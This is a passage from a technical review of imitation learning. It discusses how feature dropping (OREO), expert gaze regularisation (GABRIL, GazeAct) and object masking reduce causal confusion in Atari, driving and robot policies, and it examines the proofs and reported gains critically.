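In the retest, OREO scored 1,080 on ordinary DemonAttack and cloning scored 734, so the earlier zero was probably specific to the data or training set-up used then. But OREO again helped no more with the cue on the screen than without it.

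Banayeeanzade and colleagues left OREO out of their own CARLA experiments because it trained too slowly.

### Weakening a cue without removing it

Pfrommer and colleagues object that random dropping only weakens a policy's reliance on a nuisance variable. The policy still receives the variable whenever it acts, so a variable that behaves very differently than it did in the recordings can still change the policy's action.

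Another problem is that random dropping hides causes as well as nuisance variables. In Pong, OREO hides the ball about half of the time. The policy must still predict the expert's move, so it learns to use whatever else is on the screen, including the printed digit. The same effect raised the brake light's weight from 0 to 0.48 in the calculation above.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that OREO doesn't work out what causes the expert's actions. They say that finding the right variables in an image, and the causal relations between them, is still an open problem. They consider it reasonable to encourage the policy to pay attention to every object until someone solves it.

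This is a good practical argument for Atari, where the OREO paper's re-implementation of the graph search did worse than OREO on most of the games tested. It is less convincing for a car with a brake light on its dashboard. If a designer already suspects the light, covering it is simpler and removes its influence entirely. OREO is most useful when nobody knows which feature to suspect. It also works only on images, so it couldn't replace the graph search on MountainCar or Hopper.

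Park and colleagues tried learning which features to drop, instead of choosing them at random. They tested Drop-Bottleneck, which drops features that are redundant for predicting a chosen target, on four confounded games. With the expert's action as the target, it scored higher than OREO on CrazyClimber (60,997 against 55,523) but lower on the other three games, including Pong (8.2 against 14.2). Park and colleagues point out that a nuisance variable also helps to predict the expert's action, so a method that keeps predictive features will not necessarily drop it.

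The same concern applies to *TransMASK* (2026), which uses the gradients from imitation learning to find the parts of a robot's state that matter for predicting the action, and suppresses the rest. It can use object outlines from a pretrained vision-language model, so nobody has to list the objects by hand. The method should help with clutter unrelated to the task. But in recordings of a driver, the brake light is one of the best predictors of braking, so choosing features by predictive value alone would favor keeping it.

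### Masking in later driving and robot policies

Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Imitating with Sequential Masks*, adapted OREO to driving from a sequence of overhead pictures. Their method, SEMI, chooses which codes to drop and applies that mask to the whole sequence. An early version, trained on about four hours of a person's driving, had a 45% lower collision rate in CARLA than methods without masking. It also drove more slowly, so some of the improvement may come from caution rather than better cues.

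The most drastic remedy for a driving policy that is harmed by its memory is to remove all past frames from its input. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) credits Yann LeCun and colleagues with first reporting the problem and proposing this solution, and says leading imitation methods still prefer single-frame input. Its own system keeps several frames and masks their features according to what they represent. Like *ChauffeurNet*, this keeps some useful motion information, but someone has to decide what to mask.

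*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists the random dropping in *ChauffeurNet* among the main remedies for causal confusion in driving. It criticizes these remedies for focusing on noise in the planner's inputs, and proposes also supervising the planner's output with what the car perceives.

Hiding part of the image can help a robot work with a different partner from the one in its training data. In *Robots that Collaborate* (2026), a robot first practices a shared task with a person and later does it with another robot. The policy could come to depend on the person's clothing or body shape. To prevent this, the method finds the person in each training image, enlarges the outline slightly to catch edges and shadows, and either fills the area with random colors or paints over it with an image-generating model.

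These replacements make the person's appearance an unreliable cue while leaving the surrounding workspace intact. They also avoid a weakness of filling an area with zeros, which lets the network easily detect when something is hidden and learn a separate rule for those images. As with the trail of dots, though, the designers had to know in advance which part of the image would change.

Dropping too much of the input may harm a policy. Chen and colleagues trained a cube-passing policy with about half of its image features hidden, and it almost always failed when given all of them. OREO also hides about half of its codes, but it drops them in groups and rescales the remaining features. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which of these differences matters.

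*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) masks objects while the policy is acting instead of during training, so it works with large pretrained robot policies without retraining them. Someone marks the target object in the first image, and the system tracks it. At each step, the policy makes one prediction from the normal image and another from a copy with the object hidden. The method then favors actions that are more likely when the object is visible than when it is hidden.

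Suppose a pedestrian is in the road, the brake light is off, and the policy brakes with probability 0.3. With the pedestrian hidden, the probability falls to 0.1. If we multiply each action's original probability by the ratio of that probability to its value with the pedestrian hidden, braking gets 0.3 × (0.3/0.1) = 0.9 and not braking gets 0.7 × (0.7/0.9) = 0.54. After rescaling the results to sum to one, the probability of braking is 0.62. The correction makes braking the more likely action by amplifying the small influence that the pedestrian already had. If the policy had ignored the pedestrian, both predictions would have been the same and the correction would have changed nothing.

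## Using the expert's gaze to mark relevant features

Random dropping treats the ball in Pong and the scoreboard alike, because it has no information about which of them the player uses. Where the player looks can provide some of that information, since people mostly look at what they need for the task. An eye tracker can record this during the demonstrations, so nobody has to answer separate queries.

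Banayeeanzade and colleagues use recordings of the expert's gaze in GABRIL (gaze-based regularization in imitation learning). Their method adds a term to the behavior cloning loss that encourages the network to be most active in the parts of the image where the expert looked. The trained policy runs without an eye tracker.

### From eye positions to a training signal

The tracker gives one point (x, y) per frame. GABRIL draws a soft round spot at each point, from k frames before the present frame i to k frames after it, and adds the spots together:

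mask = Σⱼ α^|j| · N( (xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|) ), for j from −k to k

Here N is a two-dimensional normal distribution centered on the gaze point, and γ sets its width. Because α and β are below 1, spots from more distant frames are fainter and wider. On Atari, α is 0.7 and β is 0.99, so a gaze point five frames away has 17% of the weight of a current one, and its spot is 5% wider. GABRIL then rescales the mask to run from 0 to 1. If the eyes rest on the ball for several frames, the spots overlap and add up, while a rapid jump barely shows in the mask.

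Earlier frames matter because people usually look at an object before touching it. In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025) found that people making tea did so an average of 0.18 seconds before contact. Later frames are available because training happens after the recording, and they are useful because people attend to a target before their eyes move to it. Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022) explain this in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, a review of 60 studies of driving, walking and flying.

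Training then compares the mask with the network's own activity:

1. The image encoder turns the frame into a grid with many numbers in each cell.
2. GABRIL averages the absolute values of these numbers, which gives one activity level per cell.
3. A softmax turns the levels into positive shares that add up to one.
4. GABRIL enlarges this map to the size of the image and computes its mean squared difference from the gaze mask.
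5. It multiplies the difference by a weight λ and adds the result to the ordinary cloning loss.

### Does the argument hold?

Banayeeanzade and colleagues motivate the method with a short proof, from two premises, that the policy's action will not depend on nuisance variables. Let g be the gaze mask, s the values of the causes, and t and t′ two settings of the nuisance variables.

1. Changing the nuisance variables from outside does not change where the expert looks, so p(g | do(s, t)) = p(g | do(s, t′)).
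2. The features that the policy uses can be recovered exactly from the gaze mask.

The mask has the same distribution whatever values the nuisance variables take (first premise), and the action depends on the image only through the mask (second premise). So the action's distribution doesn't depend on the nuisance variables either.

The second premise is too strong for a useful policy. A driver looks at the same spot whether a traffic light is red or green, so a policy whose features were all determined by the gaze mask could not tell the two colors apart. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that a good policy needs more information than gaze provides, and that recovery therefore fails in practice. The proof therefore does not cover the trained network, whose features can include information about a nuisance variable. The added loss only makes the network less active away from the gaze point,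 and later layers can still amplify a weak signal from the brake light.

The first premise fails if a nuisance variable attracts the expert's eyes, for example if a driver glances down whenever the brake light comes on. Such distraction is more likely when the expert is busy. In an experiment by Martinez-Cedillo and colleagues, people making tea or a sandwich looked at irrelevant objects more often when counting backward in threes than in ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding episodes in which the player or driver was distracted.

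Even if the first premise holds, gaze can mark irrelevant features. A driver who checks the dashboard every ten seconds, whatever it shows, satisfies the premise, but the resulting masks will encourage the network to respond to the dashboard.

The opposite error occurs when people respond to something without looking at it. Drivers use road markings at the edge of their vision to stay in their lane, and walkers step over obstacles they have not looked at. Vater and colleagues conclude that it is hard to infer from eye movements alone what information someone has used. In *Detection of brake lights while distracted* (2019), people performed a memory task at a fixed point on a driving video while watching for brake lights in their lane. They could detect the lights wherever that point was, but they were slower and missed more when the lights were farther from it. A gaze mask would mark the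 memory task and leave out the lights, even though the lights are a reason to brake. GABRIL's added loss would then work against the cloning loss, and λ determines which has more influence.

### Results on Atari

The 1,160 minutes of human play described earlier include gaze recordings for all 15 games. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared GABRIL with several other gaze methods, including GRIL and gaze-modulated dropout. GRIL trains a network to predict the gaze point as well as the action. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced gaze-modulated dropout, which drops fewer features near the gaze point than elsewhere. The table gives percentage gains over ordinary cloning.

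| Method | Mean, ordinary screen | Median, ordinary screen | Mean, cue shown | Median, cue shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIL | 5.2% | 1.8% | 12.8% | 8.6% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 15.8% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 8.8% | 27.1% | 21.5% |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 16.1% | 29.3% | 25.4% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% | 21.2% | 32.7% | 27.0% |

On ordinary screens, GABRIL's average gain only equals that of OREO, which needs no gaze data. GABRIL gains more than OREO when the screen shows the previous action, as we would expect from a method that corrects causal confusion. OREO's gains did not follow this pattern.

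Adding the previous action lowers scores by an average per game of about 30% for cloning, 31% for OREO and 22% for GABRIL. Gaze therefore makes the policy less vulnerable to the cue, but most of the damage remains.

This test is also unusually favorable to the first premise. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe the cue as an addition to the training images, so the players probably never saw it and their gaze could not respond to it. A driver would see a real brake light.

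Gaze recordings for part of the data may be enough. On Seaquest and DemonAttack, Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained on all the demonstrations, and the policy still performed reasonably well with only 20% of the gaze data. If the recording time was split evenly between games, 20% is about 15 minutes of eye tracking per game.

### Results in driving, and two large percentages

For driving, they chose ten of the 44 tasks in Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator, because these seemed most likely to lead to causal confusion. They recorded 20 demonstrations of each task, 71 minutes in total. GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. Because the driving score is a percentage, these gains could be percentage points or relative to cloning's score, and the paper doesn't specify which.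 They trained only one model per method, so the results don't show how much the gains vary between training runs.

The paper's abstract gives much larger figures, 179% for Atari and 76% for driving, but these compare improvements over cloning rather than scores. If one method beats cloning by 10% and another by 20%, the second improvement is "100% more" than the first, although the second score is only about 9% higher. The 76% implies that the next-best driving method gained a little under 5. The 179% does not match the published Atari averages. GRIL is the next-best method that also works by adding a loss, and GABRIL's gain is 150% larger than GRIL's on ordinary screens and 112% larger on confounded ones.

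Banayeeanzade and colleagues name two main limitations of GABRIL. Eye tracking can be difficult or noisy when the expert moves around in an open environment. GABRIL is also not designed for misleading cues that are spread over time, such as the paddle's movement in Pong. A player may watch the paddle for good reason, and gaze can't be used to separate a useful cue from a misleading one in the same place.

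### Earlier gaze methods

Gaze-modulated dropout also affects the policy after training. Chen, Liu and colleagues set the highest drop probability to 0.7, for areas far from the gaze point. When the policy drives, the method multiplies features in those areas by 0.3 instead of dropping them at random. It therefore needs a gaze map at every step, which a second network predicts from the image. The best combination in the table above also needs this map.

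They tested the method in a racing simulator, training on two tracks and testing on those two and three new ones. On the new tracks, predicted gaze maps reduced steering error by 23.5% compared with uniform dropout, and the driver's real gaze reduced it by 28.3%. The training tracks showed little difference. Both versions also beat a control that always favored the center of the image, so the benefit did not come only from drivers' tendency to look straight ahead.

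Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, had already developed a loss that needs no gaze once training is over. They reason that a look is good evidence that something matters, but that the absence of a look is weak evidence that it doesn't, because people also use memory and peripheral vision. Their coverage-based loss is intended to penalize the network only for missing places where the expert looked:

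Σ g · log(g / f)

Here g is the share of the expert's gaze in each part of the image, and f is the share of the network's activity there. Because the shares in f add up to one, activity in places the expert doesn't look at still raises the loss, which reaches zero only when f equals g. But the loss is asymmetric. If the expert looks only at the ball and the network's activity is split equally between ball and paddle, the loss is 0.69 nats. If the expert looks at both equally, the loss grows without limit as the network's share of activity at the paddle approaches zero.

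Saran and colleagues reported that their loss improved on cloning by an average of 95% across 20 Atari games, with 15 minutes of human play per game. They also found that showing the previous action lowered scores by 34.0% with the loss and 47.8% without it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues later found that the same loss improved on cloning by only 1.4% on ordinary screens and 0.8% on confounded ones. The choice of data may explain much of the gap. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded new games because cloning had scored poorly on the older data set, and a low baseline makes percentage gains larger.

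### Gaze for robot arms

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on real robots. Twenty people operated a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on an eye-tracking screen, producing 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. The researchers used these to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions. The loss they added has the same form as the coverage-based one, and the trained robot needs no gaze data.

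Using gaze raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6% over 18 tasks with 100 trials each, and success improved on every task. Half of the trials changed the scene by moving objects, altering their appearance or adding new ones. The gain was 10.0 percentage points in those trials and 11.0 in familiar scenes. If gaze had helped mainly by making the robot less dependent on misleading surroundings, we would expect a larger gain when the surroundings changed. Pani and colleagues did not deliberately add a misleading cue, so their results are better evidence that gaze helps robots find the right object than that it corrects causal confusion.

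On six of the tasks, they replaced the human gaze with other targets.

| Target for the network's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal attention everywhere | 49.5% |
| Center of the image | 55.5% |
| Predictions of a general gaze model | 67.2% |
| Real human gaze | 73.5% |

Real gaze did best on all six, but predicted gaze gave more than half of the improvement without eye tracking. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses only predicted gaze. The loss weight needs careful tuning. Making it ten times larger erased the gain from real gaze, and at 10,000 times the best value, success fell to 38.0%.

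*ActGaze* (2026) uses no human gaze. It alters parts of the image, measures how much each change affects the policy's predicted action, and trains the policy to attend to the parts with the largest effect. This improved performance on four real tasks requiring high precision. But if a policy already follows the brake light, altering the light will change its action, and the method will mark the light as relevant. The paper lists this as a limitation and notes that biases in the initial policy can persist through later rounds of training.

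### Marking objects and describing them

People can also deliberately indicate what matters. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) let a teacher stick small printed markers on relevant objects and name others aloud during the demonstration. In their coffee-making study, attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds.

Training has two stages. In the first, the policy learns from images with everything blacked out except the marked and named objects, and part of its encoder learns to output the markers' positions. In the second, another encoder learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or speech.

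In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the center too, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, CIVIL also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labeled with the block's position, which probably helped it when the block was in the center.

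Those extra images also guard against a weakness in the second stage. If a cup always stands next to a bowl in the demonstrations, the second encoder could learn to infer the cup's position from the bowl's, and the confusion would return. Extra images that show the cup and bowl in unrelated positions prevent this.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) gets a mask directly from language. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each of 19 numbers describing the scene as relevant or irrelevant. The resulting mask resembles a candidate graph but requires no search. The method learns a reward function instead of cloning actions, and it penalizes the reward function if the predicted reward changes when an irrelevant number changes. It needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that received the instruction without a mask.

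With clear instructions, the language model's masks included every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers they kept were irrelevant. With vague instructions, such as "Stay away", the masks missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and nearly half of the numbers they kept were irrelevant. Setting rejected numbers to zero worked poorly with these masks, because the learner loses any relevant number that the mask wrongly leaves out. With a penalty, the learner can still use that number, and strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh the mask's mistake.
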